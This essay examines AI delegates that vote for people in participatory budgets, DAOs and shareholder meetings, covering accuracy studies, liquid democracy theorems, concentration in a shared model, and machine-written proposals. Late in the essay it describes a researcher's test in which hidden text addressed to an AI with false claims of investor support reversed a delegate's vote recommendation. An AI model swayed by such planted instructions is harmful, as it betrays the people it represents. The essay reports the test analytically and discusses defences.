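Part of this drop comes from the measure, because random ballots match less often when the list is longer. With 33 projects, they would match 3% of the time if everyone chose one project and about 8% if everyone chose three. With five projects, they would match 20% of the time for one choice and 30% for two. The AI ballots in Aarau therefore seem to have been little better than guesses, while those in the US elections were far better than the 50% expected by chance. The US data included voters' ideology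 and party, which largely determine how Americans vote.

Missing information may have been a bigger problem in Aarau than weak models. A conventional prediction program trained on the same survey answers did only slightly better than the language models. Removing people's project preferences from the models' instructions reduced the match by 18.1%, more than removing any other kind of information. Removing their political interests reduced it by only 3.5%. Newer models would probably read proposals better than the ones in this study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but they would still have to guess at anything the voter hadn't told them.

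When an AI simulated the same voter on different kinds of ballot, its choices agreed only 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people. The human figure is high partly because of how the ballots were produced. People in the real vote distributed ten points among projects, and the researchers derived the simpler ballots from those points, which left little room for them to differ.

The AI ballots also matched some groups of voters better than others. In Aarau, the match was better for those who supported projects for families, public space or the environment, and worse for those who supported projects for the elderly. In the US elections, it was better for left-wing voters and worse for white voters. Majumdar and colleagues attribute these patterns to psychological biases, such as emotional reactions, conformity and a preference for quick benefits. This explanation is less certain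 than the patterns themselves, because their method identifies which traits predict a match but not why.

### Why proportional rules were less sensitive to the errors

Although the AI voters' individual ballots in Aarau were poor, they often elected many of the same projects as the people did. The overlap depended heavily on the counting rule. A common rule, called utilitarian greedy, funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, the winners matched 69.9% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

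Suppose a town's 100 voters are deciding how to spend 10,000 francs. A playground and a concert stage would each use the whole budget, and the playground gets 52 votes to the stage's 48. If AI delegates wrongly move five votes from the playground to the stage, the town spends its entire budget on the stage under the greedy rule.

Under equal shares each voter has 100 francs, so neither project's supporters can afford it. A bench that costs 2,000 francs can win with 30 supporters, who have 3,000 between them. It still wins if the delegates miss ten of those supporters, provided the other 20 haven't spent their money on other projects.

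The advantage of equal shares over the greedy rule is partly an effect of measurement, because equal shares elects many more projects, which makes matches more likely. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. The advantage also comes from cheap projects that win under almost any set of ballots. When 80% of Aarau's voters were left out, 84% of the winners stayed the same. This stability limits the damage from inaccurate delegates, but it also makes a close match between the winners weak evidence that the delegates understood the voters.

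### Agreement with the winning side

High agreement can also mislead in DAOs. In *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent chose a vote on each of 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its choices matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, while people who had voted on at least five proposals matched the outcome 76.6% of the time on average.

Most of the outcomes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and at least 99% in half the votes. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60%, the agent's agreement fell to 54%. It was 58% when there were two options, not much better than chance, and 42% when there were more.

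The agent could also see how the voting was going, but this made little difference. When Capponi and colleagues gave it only what was available at the start of each vote, it still matched 91.7% of the outcomes. It probably did well mainly by recognising the kind of proposal that DAOs approve, though some of the older proposals may also have been in the model's training data.

A delegate can vote with the winning side often without voting faithfully for the person it represents. If a member votes with the winning side on 76.6% of a set of yes-or-no proposals, a perfectly faithful delegate would do the same. A delegate that votes with the winning side on 92.5% of those proposals must vote against the member on at least 15.9% of them, the difference between the two figures. It could do so on as many as 30.9%, if the delegate and the member are never on the losing side together.

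DAO-AI's instructions were to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, not to represent a member. There is little evidence that it did this better than the voters. Token prices rose after roughly half of its choices and a similar share of the winning options, which were mostly the same as its choices.

### What people choose to tell their delegates

People may also have reasons not to tell a delegate everything. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal. The group's decision is a number, the average of what the two delegates ask for. Each delegate starts from the model's default, its guess about what people in general want, and moves towards its owner's true preference as the owner reveals more:

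delegate's number = λ × owner's number + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ rises from 0, when the owner reveals nothing, to 1, when the owner reveals everything. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their own number, plus a penalty for revealing information. The penalty for revealing everything is infinite, so nobody does it.

In the paper's simulations, λ equals the share r that a person reveals, and the cost is −ln(1 − r). Suppose the default is 5, one person wants 8 and the other wants 2. Their influences cancel out, so the decision stays at 5. For each person, the benefit of revealing slightly more is their distance from the default times their distance from the decision, or 3 × 3 = 9. The extra cost is 1/(1 − r). Setting these equal gives r = 8/9.

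If both want 8, revealing more brings the decision closer to what they want, so the benefit shrinks to 3 × 3(1 − r). Setting this equal to the cost gives r = 2/3. The same method works when their preferences are different but on the same side of the default:

| What they want | Share each reveals | Decision through delegates | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 89% and 89% | 5 | 5 |
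| 8 and 8 | 67% and 67% | 7 | 8 |
| 8 and 6 | 81% and nothing | 6.2 | 7 |

People who agree reveal less, because each relies partly on the other to do the explaining, so two people who both want 8 end up with 7. Each loses 1 from the missed target and 1.1 from revealing information. Delegation is still better for them if each would lose more than 2.1 by taking part in person.

Delegation also favours people whose views are close to the default. The person who wants 6 says nothing and gets 6.2, which is closer to their preference than the 7 they would get in person, while the person who wants 8 does more work and gets a worse result. Whoever sets the model's default therefore influences the decision without having a vote.

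In the model, people can withhold information but can't lie. Real people could lie, and averaging gives them a reason to. Someone who wants 8 and expects a decision of 7 might tell their delegate they want 10, to pull the average up.

### A biased delegate or no vote

For a single person facing a yes-or-no question, a delegate is better than abstaining if it votes as its owner would more than half the time. If it does so with probability q, it adds 2q − 1 votes to the owner's side on average. At the 84.5% accuracy from the US elections, that is 0.69 of a vote, while abstaining adds nothing. However, a delegate can have high average accuracy because it is right on routine questions, yet be wrong whenever its owner disagrees with most people, so that the owner's dissent is never counted.

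Delegates that are each right more often than not can still give the group the wrong result. Suppose 200 of an association's 1,000 members vote on a proposal themselves. Of the other 800, 320 support it and 480 oppose it. The table gives the expected votes for and against in two cases, one where 120 of the 200 active voters are in favour and one where 80 are:

| Who votes | 120 of the active voters in favour | 80 of the active voters in favour |
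|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 members | 440–560, fails | 400–600, fails |
| Only the 200 active voters | 120–80, passes | 80–120, fails |
| Active voters, plus delegates that are right 80% of the time | 472–528, fails | 432–568, fails |
| Active voters, plus delegates that are right for 95% of supporters and 65% of opponents | 592–408, passes | 552–448, passes |

Delegates that make mistakes equally often in both directions shrink the absent members' margin but don't reverse it. In the first case, they correct the wrong result that low turnout would have caused. The delegates in the last row are almost as accurate overall, at 77%, and even those representing opponents are right more often than not. But the mistakes in that row mostly favour the proposal, so the delegates fail to correct the result in the first case, and in the second they pass a proposal that would have failed without them.

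A lean like this is plausible. Karim considers language models too agreeable and instructs Cybergov's models not to be. If many delegates run on one provider's model, they will probably share whatever lean it has.

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether AI ballots could make up for missing voters, using data from 252 people in Aarau who had voted and completed surveys before and after the vote. They removed the ballots of people whose answers suggested they were likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, and replaced some with AI ballots. Under the equal shares voting rule, AI ballots for 94 of the 126 least engaged voters restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters did. This is encouraging, but people who actually abstain may be harder to predict than these voters, and they are less likely to have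 given a delegate any information.

An AI delegate could vote when it is confident and ask the person it represents about the rest. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which a language model, given someone's earlier votes on policy statements, made accurate and well-calibrated predictions of their later ones, meaning that when it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time. With such a delegate, someone with forty resolutions to vote on might have to read only five. This would help most if the five included the issues on which the person's views were unusual, but the model may be confidently wrong about those and vote without asking.

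Some people also abstain on purpose, because they feel they know too little or because they want a vote to fail for lack of turnout. A delegate that votes for them anyway misrepresents them whichever side it chooses. The group's permission matters too. Shreves reports that Event Horizon, a company with a grant to bring more human voters into Arbitrum's DAO, attracted only 10 to 15 per proposal against a target of 2,625 participants. It then switched, without the community's agreement, to AI agents that cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. When the company's one-year delegation ran out around September 2025, the DAO did not renew it.

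## How delegation to a few AI models concentrates influence

A group that allows delegation has to consider how many people rely on the same delegate as well as how well each delegate votes, because one bad judgement can misdirect thousands of votes at once. DAOs already have this problem with human delegates. AI delegates could make the problem harder to see, because thousands of them may look independent while running on the same model.

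### Popular delegates and large holders in DAOs

Across 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals, token holders delegated 17% of voting tokens on average. These delegations were concentrated among the most popular delegates. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones. Active voters attracted more delegations, so people seem to have chosen their delegates with some care.

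In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them (81%), the top ten holders had more than half the voting power. Delegation explains only part of this concentration. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, the ten largest delegates had hardly more power than the ten largest direct voters. The gap between the two groups was widest in Gitcoin, at 19.5 percentage points. Delegation reduced concentration only in 0x Protocol, which lets a holder split votes among several delegates.

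Some of the remaining concentration comes from services that people use for reasons other than voting. Curve, a DAO that runs a cryptocurrency exchange, gives its members the most votes and income if they lock up their tokens for four years. A company called Convex locks tokens on its users' behalf and gives them a substitute they can sell at any time. Users get most of the income, but Convex gets the votes and now holds 53% of Curve's voting power. AI delegates could spread in the same way if a popular wallet app offered one as a convenience.

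In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) report that Tally, a website where token holders choose delegates, sorts candidates by voting power, which helps the largest ones attract still more. They also found that delegates' records often didn't match the priorities holders had expressed in online forums. This comparison covers only holders who post, and in several of the forums the typical user had posted once.

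Droll, Kaushik and Messias, in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, propose using AI to recommend human delegates who share a holder's values. This could spread votes more widely, but if everyone used the same recommender, whoever ran it could steer delegations without holding any votes. Droll et al. also warn that someone could poison the model.

### Why choosing a better-informed delegate can backfire

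Suppose 99 people vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, so their majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose one of them is better informed and right two thirds of the time. If the other 98 all delegate to her, each has made a sensible choice, but the group is now right only two thirds of the time because its decision depends on her opinion alone.

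Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, give a similar example in which the popular voter is right 80% of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer, while delegating to the popular voter still gives it only 80% of the time.

They then ask whether voters could avoid the problem by following a cleverer rule. Under liquid democracy, people can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who can pass it on. In the model, each voter knows some of the others and can tell which of them are better informed than she is by at least a set amount. A rule is local if each voter decides using only this information. For example, a voter might delegate only if at least three of her acquaintances are better informed by that amount.

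A good delegation rule should sometimes help, meaning that there are arbitrarily large groups whose accuracy it raises by at least some fixed amount. It should also do no harm, meaning that any loss of accuracy shrinks to zero as groups get larger. Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule meets both requirements, even though voters in their model delegate only to people who are better informed.

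The proof uses the fact that voters can't see how many others are making the same choice. Any rule that sometimes helps must lead voters to delegate in some situation, such as when three of a person's ten acquaintances are better informed. One can then construct a large group in which many voters are in this situation and all have the same three better-informed acquaintances. Those three people collect many votes. The rest vote directly and are just accurate enough that the whole group would reliably get the right answer by a modest margin if nobody delegated. When all three are wrong, the votes they hold reverse the result.

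The loss this construction guarantees can be small. If each popular voter is right 80% of the time, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases, whereas a single popular voter would be wrong in 20%. The theorem therefore shows that delegation cannot be guaranteed to be safe, but gives little indication of how much damage delegation usually does.

### Limits on delegated votes

A cap on how many votes one delegate can hold prevents the worst losses. The table returns to the group of 99 and assumes that each delegate is right two thirds of the time, independently of the others:

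| Number of delegates | Votes each | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 67% |
| 3 | 33 | 74% |
| 9 | 11 | 86% |
| 33 | 3 | 98% |
| None, all 99 vote directly | 1 | 98% |

With a cap of three votes per delegate, delegation does about as well as direct voting and spares two thirds of the group the work. The cap can be higher if the delegates are more accurate. If they were right 80% of the time, nine of them would be enough for the group to be right 98% of the time.

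Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their procedure, GreedyCap, finds the voter whom the most people consider better informed than themselves, assigns that voter delegations up to the cap, sets everyone involved aside and repeats. It meets both requirements if nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong, and if the cap rises with the number of voters but more slowly than the square root of that number's logarithm. For a million voters, that square root is about 3.7. The theorem doesn't give an exact cap for any particular group, but this figure suggests how low the cap has to be for the proof to work.

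The condition about extreme voters is necessary because even one delegation can make the group less accurate when a vote is close. Suppose the other voters are certain to leave the right answer one vote short of a majority, and the last two voters are right one third and two thirds of the time. If both vote, the group is right unless both are wrong, so it is right 78% of the time. If the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, the group is right 67% of the time.

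A cap also needs someone to enforce it. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that a cap may be unnecessary because delegations can spread out without central control. In its models, anyone can delegate to anyone else, and chance plays a large part in whom they choose. In two of the three models, the number of votes held by the largest delegate grows only with the logarithm of the electorate's size, and delegation then helps without doing harm. Real delegation is sometimes much less even. When the German Pirate Party used liquid democracy, one linguistics professor collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* described his vote as "like a decree".

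Moderate delegation may be the best compromise. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that in simulations based on Aarau's budget vote, accuracy under two schemes peaked near 0.90 when 20% to 40% of voters delegated, then declined as each delegate represented more people. When at least 10% of voters delegated, every scheme in which delegates represented a constituency did better than letting the absent voters abstain.

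*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) goes further and argues that capping each delegate's votes and requiring a minimum number of delegates would remove the danger in any realistically large electorate, because the jury theorem would apply again. That argument holds only if delegates err independently. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026), Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues study what happens when they don't. In their model, people delegate first, and then a public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, makes some voters more reliable and others less so.

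Suppose 900 of a group's 1,000 members are right 60% of the time, whether a public report is accurate or misleading. The other 100 are right 95% of the time if the report is accurate but only 40% of the time if it is misleading. If both cases are equally likely, the 100 are better on average, at 67.5%. If the 900 spread their votes evenly among them, no delegate has more than 1% of the votes. Yet the group's accuracy drops from almost 100% to about 51%, because a misleading report now nearly always produces the wrong result. The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to people who are better informed in both cases. For an AI delegate, this would mean checking how the model performs when given false documents, as well as its average score.

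### One model behind many delegates

A cap on votes per delegate does not limit the total influence of a model that several delegates share. In the table, 33 delegates with three votes each were right 98% of the time. If all 33 were copies of one AI model that gave identical answers, each would still be within the cap, but the group would be right 67% of the time, the same as if one person held all 99 votes.

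A small lean in a shared AI model can move many votes, even though personal delegates running on it wouldn't normally give identical answers, since they represent people who want different things. Suppose a million people vote, 40% of them use AI delegates, and one model runs 30% of those delegates. Those delegates cast 120,000 votes, or 12% of the total. If an update makes them 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, 12,000 votes switch from no to yes. This raises the yes share by 1.2 points and changes the margin between yes and no by 2.4 points.

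In general, if a share *a* of voters use AI delegates, one model runs a share *m* of the delegates, and its yes votes shift by *d* points, then

change in the yes share = a × m × d.

The size of the electorate doesn't appear in this formula, so adding voters doesn't reduce the model's shift. Independent errors, by contrast, nearly cancel out in a large electorate. Among a million voters choosing at random, they typically move the yes share by only 0.05 points, compared with a shift 24 times as large from the model.

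The group would have to add up votes by model to see this shift. Looking for powerful delegates wouldn't reveal it, because each delegate has one vote. Most owners wouldn't notice it either, since nine out of ten of the model's delegates could vote exactly as before.

How often such a shift changes the result depends on how close votes usually are. The table assumes, as in the earlier example of an electorate whose opinion swings, that the yes share averages 50% with a standard deviation of five points. The model's delegates always shift 10 points towards yes:

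| Voters with AI delegates | Delegates on one model | Change in yes share | Change in margin | Results that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 2% |
| 40% | 30% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 40% | 100% | 4 points | 8 points | 29% |
| 80% | 60% | 4.8 points | 9.6 points | 33% |

The 10-point shift is an assumption, and a model's lean would probably vary between proposals. The shift could be much larger if the model provider, or someone who had hacked the provider, deliberately took over the delegates. If they controlled all 120,000 votes in the second row, with the same swings among everyone else, they would decide the outcome about 83% of the time.

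### Proxy advisers and JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Shareholder voting has depended on a few shared sources of advice since long before language models. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every resolution, so many pay a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote and often handles the voting as well. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business.

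Brian Daly, who directs the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees investment managers, partly blames regulation for the rise of proxy advisory firms. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) traces their rise to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. Investment managers gradually concluded that they had to vote on everything, and the SEC let them avoid conflicts of interest by outsourcing their voting decisions. Daly calls the result a "small oligopoly" that can influence companies without owning any shares.

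An adviser can move votes more abruptly than the model in the earlier example. If investors with 20% of a company's shares automatically follow its advice, a change from "for" to "against" moves the margin by 40 points. Many clients don't follow it automatically, however, and the advisers' influence may be weakening. *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the votes of more than 60 investors matched the two firms' standard recommendations less often in the 2025/26 season. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS, and raised concerns about concentrated market power, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

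JPMorgan's asset management arm has replaced proxy advisers with AI for its votes at US companies. It announced the change in an internal memo in January 2026 and called it an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that the arm manages over $4.5 trillion and that its new platform, Proxy IQ, is meant to cover every part of the US voting process.

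The latest documented use of Proxy IQ is for the 2026 proxy season, when most US companies hold their annual meetings. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes a plan to have it collect and analyse data from 3,000 of those meetings. People still have a formal role, since J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) provide for a proxy committee and set separate voting policies for each region. No known public account shows how Proxy IQ changed any vote. US funds must disclose their votes each year, but those disclosures don't show what the platform recommended or how often people overruled it.

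Proxy IQ moves influence over JPMorgan's votes from outside advisers to JPMorgan's own staff and the model they use. It adds no votes, because JPMorgan's funds could already vote their shares. If every large investor built its own system and the systems made different mistakes, shareholder voting would depend less on any one source of advice than it does now. But if the systems all ran on one provider's model, the investors would again share a source of advice, and it would be less visible. Companies usually know what ISS has recommended and can dispute it in public, but they might never learn that five investors had voted against a director because the model they shared had misread a page of a report.

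According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), Daly supports managers using AI to help them decide how to vote, but says systems that can also carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. ESG Dive reports that Daly also wants such systems to be transparent, auditable and consistent. An audit of one manager's system wouldn't reveal how many other managers use the same model, so a regulator would have to collect that information separately.

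### The case for personal AI delegates

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues that AI delegates could reduce concentration. People don't have time for the thousands of decisions a DAO makes, so they delegate to a prominent member and have no influence after that. Buterin would instead give each person their own AI model, which would learn their views from what they write and say, vote for them, and ask them about important questions when unsure. The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, also plans AI delegates, called "digital twins", that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly.

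A small example shows why this could help. Suppose 30 members of a DAO, with one vote each, have delegated to the same person. Twenty of them would vote yes on a proposal and ten would vote no. The human delegate votes yes, so the result is 30 to 0. If each member instead had a personal AI delegate that voted as the member would 80% of the time, the result would be 18 to 12 on average, much closer to the members' own 20 to 10 split. Even if all the AI delegates shared a model that made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the average result would be about 21 to 9.

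Personal delegates could also reduce large holders' influence by increasing turnout. At the 15% turnout in the earlier example, someone who owns 10% of all tokens casts two thirds of the votes. If AI delegates raised turnout to 60%, the same person would cast one sixth. But delegates can do little about concentrated ownership. Where ten holders own most of the tokens, those ten win whenever they agree, however everyone else's delegates vote.

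AI delegates compare less favourably with human delegates once one model serves many groups. A popular human delegate usually has power in a few DAOs, while one model could run delegates in hundreds, including delegates for people who used to vote for themselves. Buterin's argument therefore depends on people using many different models, controlling their own delegates, and keeping their information private.

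The benefit of having many models depends on how different their errors are. Suppose 40% of voters use AI delegates and a model typically leans 10 points one way or the other on a given proposal. If these voters all use one model, the yes share typically moves by 4 points. If they divide evenly among ten models whose leans are independent, it moves by about 1.3 points. But if the leans have a correlation of 0.34, the average error correlation that *SynthAVE* measured between model families, it moves by about 2.5 points. If the ten are different brands built on the same underlying model, it still moves by 4 points.

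User control means that only the owner decides how the delegate votes. The owner should be able to write its instructions, see a vote before it becomes final, overrule it, switch to another model, and decide when the model updates. Running a fixed version on their own computer protects owners from a provider's changes, but that version keeps any bias it already has, and attackers have more time to learn how to fool it. Many people would probably accept the default model and settings in their wallet app, which would return much of the control to the app's maker.

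Privacy matters because a good delegate has to know a lot about its owner. A provider that stores this information for thousands of voters could predict how they will vote and work out which are easiest to persuade. Secret ballots also help, because they prevent vote buyers from checking whether a delegate voted as promised.

Privacy also makes it harder to tell how many votes depend on one model. If delegates keep both their votes and their models secret, a DAO in which one model casts 12% of the votes looks the same as one with a hundred different models. A DAO could ask each delegate to report its model by secret ballot and publish only the totals, but it would need a way to verify the reports.

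## Machine-written proposals and public comments

A delegate, whether a person or an AI model, can vote only on the proposals put forward. The people who write those proposals and set the order of votes can therefore shape the result before voting starts, as can people who send officials comments on a draft. AI models now write both proposals and comments for almost nothing, while officials and voters have no more time to read them than before.

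### The power to write the options

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between a pool, a library and a park, and its members rank them like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool | Library | Park |
| 2 | Library | Park | Pool |
| 3 | Park | Pool | Library |

On a committee of three, two members prefer the pool to the library, two prefer the library to the park, and two prefer the park to the pool. Whatever the committee chooses, two members would prefer another option. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore get any option by leaving it out of the first vote. A chair who wants the park, for example, can start with the pool against the library.

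The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles like this can give whoever writes the proposals almost unlimited power. His theorem covers questions with at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. A chain of majority votes leads from any position to any other, unless some position can at least tie with every other in a majority vote, which requires an unusual balance of opinion.

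Dividing money works in much the same way. Suppose three villages share a road fund of 90 equally, and each votes for any proposal that gives it more than it has now. Village C writes the proposals:

| | A gets | B gets | C gets | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| First proposal | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 60 | 0 | 30 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 89 | B and C |

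C begins by giving up its whole share, and three majority votes later it has 89 of the 90.

This works only if the voters are shortsighted. If A had foreseen the third proposal, it would have voted against the second and kept its 45. On questions of policy, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who foresee the whole agenda limit whoever sets it to a smaller set of results, usually near the middle of their views. The agenda setter also has to know what the voters want and find a sequence of proposals that works. An AI model could make that search much easier by predicting how members will vote from their past votes and testing thousands of possible proposals against those predictions. Nobody is known to have done this. AI delegates that judge each proposal separately would vote in the shortsighted way the theorem assumes.

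### Near-duplicate options

An easier way to change a result is to add options that closely resemble existing ones. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for whether a voting rule is vulnerable to this. He called a group of options clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule passes if adding a clone never changes whether one of the group wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

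Suppose 55 of a town's 100 voters prefer a pool and 45 prefer a library. Someone then adds a second pool design, which 25 of the pool's supporters like slightly better than the original. Alternatively, someone adds a second library design that every voter ranks just below the first. The table shows which kind of building wins under three rules, including the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second:

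| Options | Most first choices | Borda count | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, one library | Pool | Pool | Pool |
| Two pools, one library | Library | Pool | Pool |
| One pool, two libraries | Pool | Library | Pool |

Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer a pool and 45 prefer a library. If the proposal with the most first choices wins, adding a second pool splits the pool's supporters 30 to 25, and the library wins with 45. The library's supporters therefore gain by proposing more pools. Under a Borda count that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, they gain by proposing more libraries. A second library pushes the pool down to third place on their 45 ballots. If every voter ranks the first library above the second, the first library beats the pool by 145 points to 110.

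Instant runoff passes Tideman's test, since it eliminates the weaker clone and transfers its votes to the other. This makes it a better choice for a group that lets anyone add options, though it can still produce the participation paradox seen in the Minneapolis election. Near-duplicates are also rarely perfect clones, and Tideman's guarantee no longer applies if some voters rank the library between the two pools.

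Before language models, writing a second credible pool design took days. A model can now write twenty in a few minutes, each with its own budget and minor changes to details such as the café.

### Cheap drafting and scarce attention

When a group votes yes or no on each proposal, similar proposals don't split the vote, but members can reword a rejected proposal and submit it again. Suppose low turnout gives an unpopular proposal a 5% chance of passing each time. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass.

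The cost of drafting used to discourage proposals that were unlikely to pass. If a proposal takes $500 worth of work and would bring its author $10,000, it is worth writing only if it has more than a 5% chance of passing. If drafting costs $1, any chance above one in 10,000 is enough. Cheap drafting helps people who only want to see what they can get away with, but it also helps members with good ideas who never had a lawyer to put those ideas in writing.

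The readers' time then becomes the limit. Suppose a committee can read 40 proposals a month and receives 40, half of them worthwhile. Models then add another 360, none worthwhile. If the committee reads 40 at random, it will find only about two of the 20 good ones on average. A quick screening that keeps 90% of the good proposals and rejects 90% of the bad ones leaves 18 good and 38 bad. The committee still can't read all 56, so it will get to about 13 of the good ones. AI could screen more accurately, but whoever wrote its instructions would help decide what the committee can vote on.

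David Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will also make citizens' initiatives, in which the public proposes a law and votes on it, cheaper and more frequent. Initiatives usually need many signatures to reach the ballot, which should limit their number. But Altman expects AI to make signatures easier to gather too, by identifying which voters to approach. The fully automated campaign he describes is fictional and set in 2029.

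In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object, ranks the grounds by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches for its users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Its designers, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a conversion near their home. The service makes it possible for people in that position to take part, but it could also leave planning offices with a detailed legal objection to nearly every new house.

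### Proposals written for an AI reader

If AI models advise people how to vote, authors can write proposals to appeal to the models. The political scientist Andrew Hall, who writes Free Systems, tested how easy this is. Outsiders can't test Proxy IQ, JPMorgan's system for shareholder votes, so Hall built a substitute. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 instructions based on the principles of ISS, a large proxy adviser, and had it judge 35 real shareholder proposals.

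With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of the 35 proposals, which means it disagreed on at most three. Three disagreements in a sample that small are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 77% to 98%. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions to improve the match, so agreement on new proposals could be lower.

The agreement rate shifted noticeably with small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders. An investor who replaces a proxy adviser with a model therefore still has to choose which principles to apply. Hall concludes that much of the ideology people complain about in proxy advice would move into the instructions.

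Hall then changed the proposals. In one test he used a personal delegate, built on Claude Opus 4.5 and instructed in his views on corporate governance. At first the delegate recommended, as Hall wanted, voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. He added text to the proposal that human readers would not see, addressed to the AI and falsely claiming that the proposal had wide support from investors and proxy advisers. The delegate then recommended voting in favour.

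Reframing a proposal in various ways persuaded a model without the ISS instructions, but had much less effect on the adviser modelled on ISS. Hall did reverse the adviser's recommendation on a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes. He added a visible section with instructions for the AI on how to evaluate the proposal, and described the proposal there as a priority for large investors.

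These two reversals show that such changes are possible with models from 2025, but Hall doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. He notes that current models often detect hidden text and object to it, and that the extra section in the Disney proposal would have looked out of place in a real one. Newer models may resist better. Both reversals relied on claims about who supported the proposal. Hall recommends instructing advisers to ignore such claims and consider only what the proposal would require the company to do.

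People also respond to wording, and campaigns have always chosen theirs carefully, but a campaign can't test fifty versions of a proposal on the same voter without the voter noticing. Anyone with access to the model behind an AI adviser can privately test that many on the model. If each version had a 5% chance of reversing the adviser's recommendation, independently of the others, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the fifty would reverse it, and the author would then submit only that version.

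Wording that sways one delegate may also sway every other delegate that uses the same model. The author of a proposal could then shift as many votes as the provider's update did in the earlier example of a million voters, without any access to the provider.

### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had targets for heat pumps, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs, as reported by Takemura,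 in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

A California air board received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

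Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. In a sponsored article in a trade magazine that August, he credited the platform with making "the ultimate difference". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If so, the 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%.

The district's staff had become suspicious because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several messages in different people's names had come from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they had written. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

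A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). These answers are good evidence that some emails carried the names of people who hadn't sent them, although all seven people could have forgotten.

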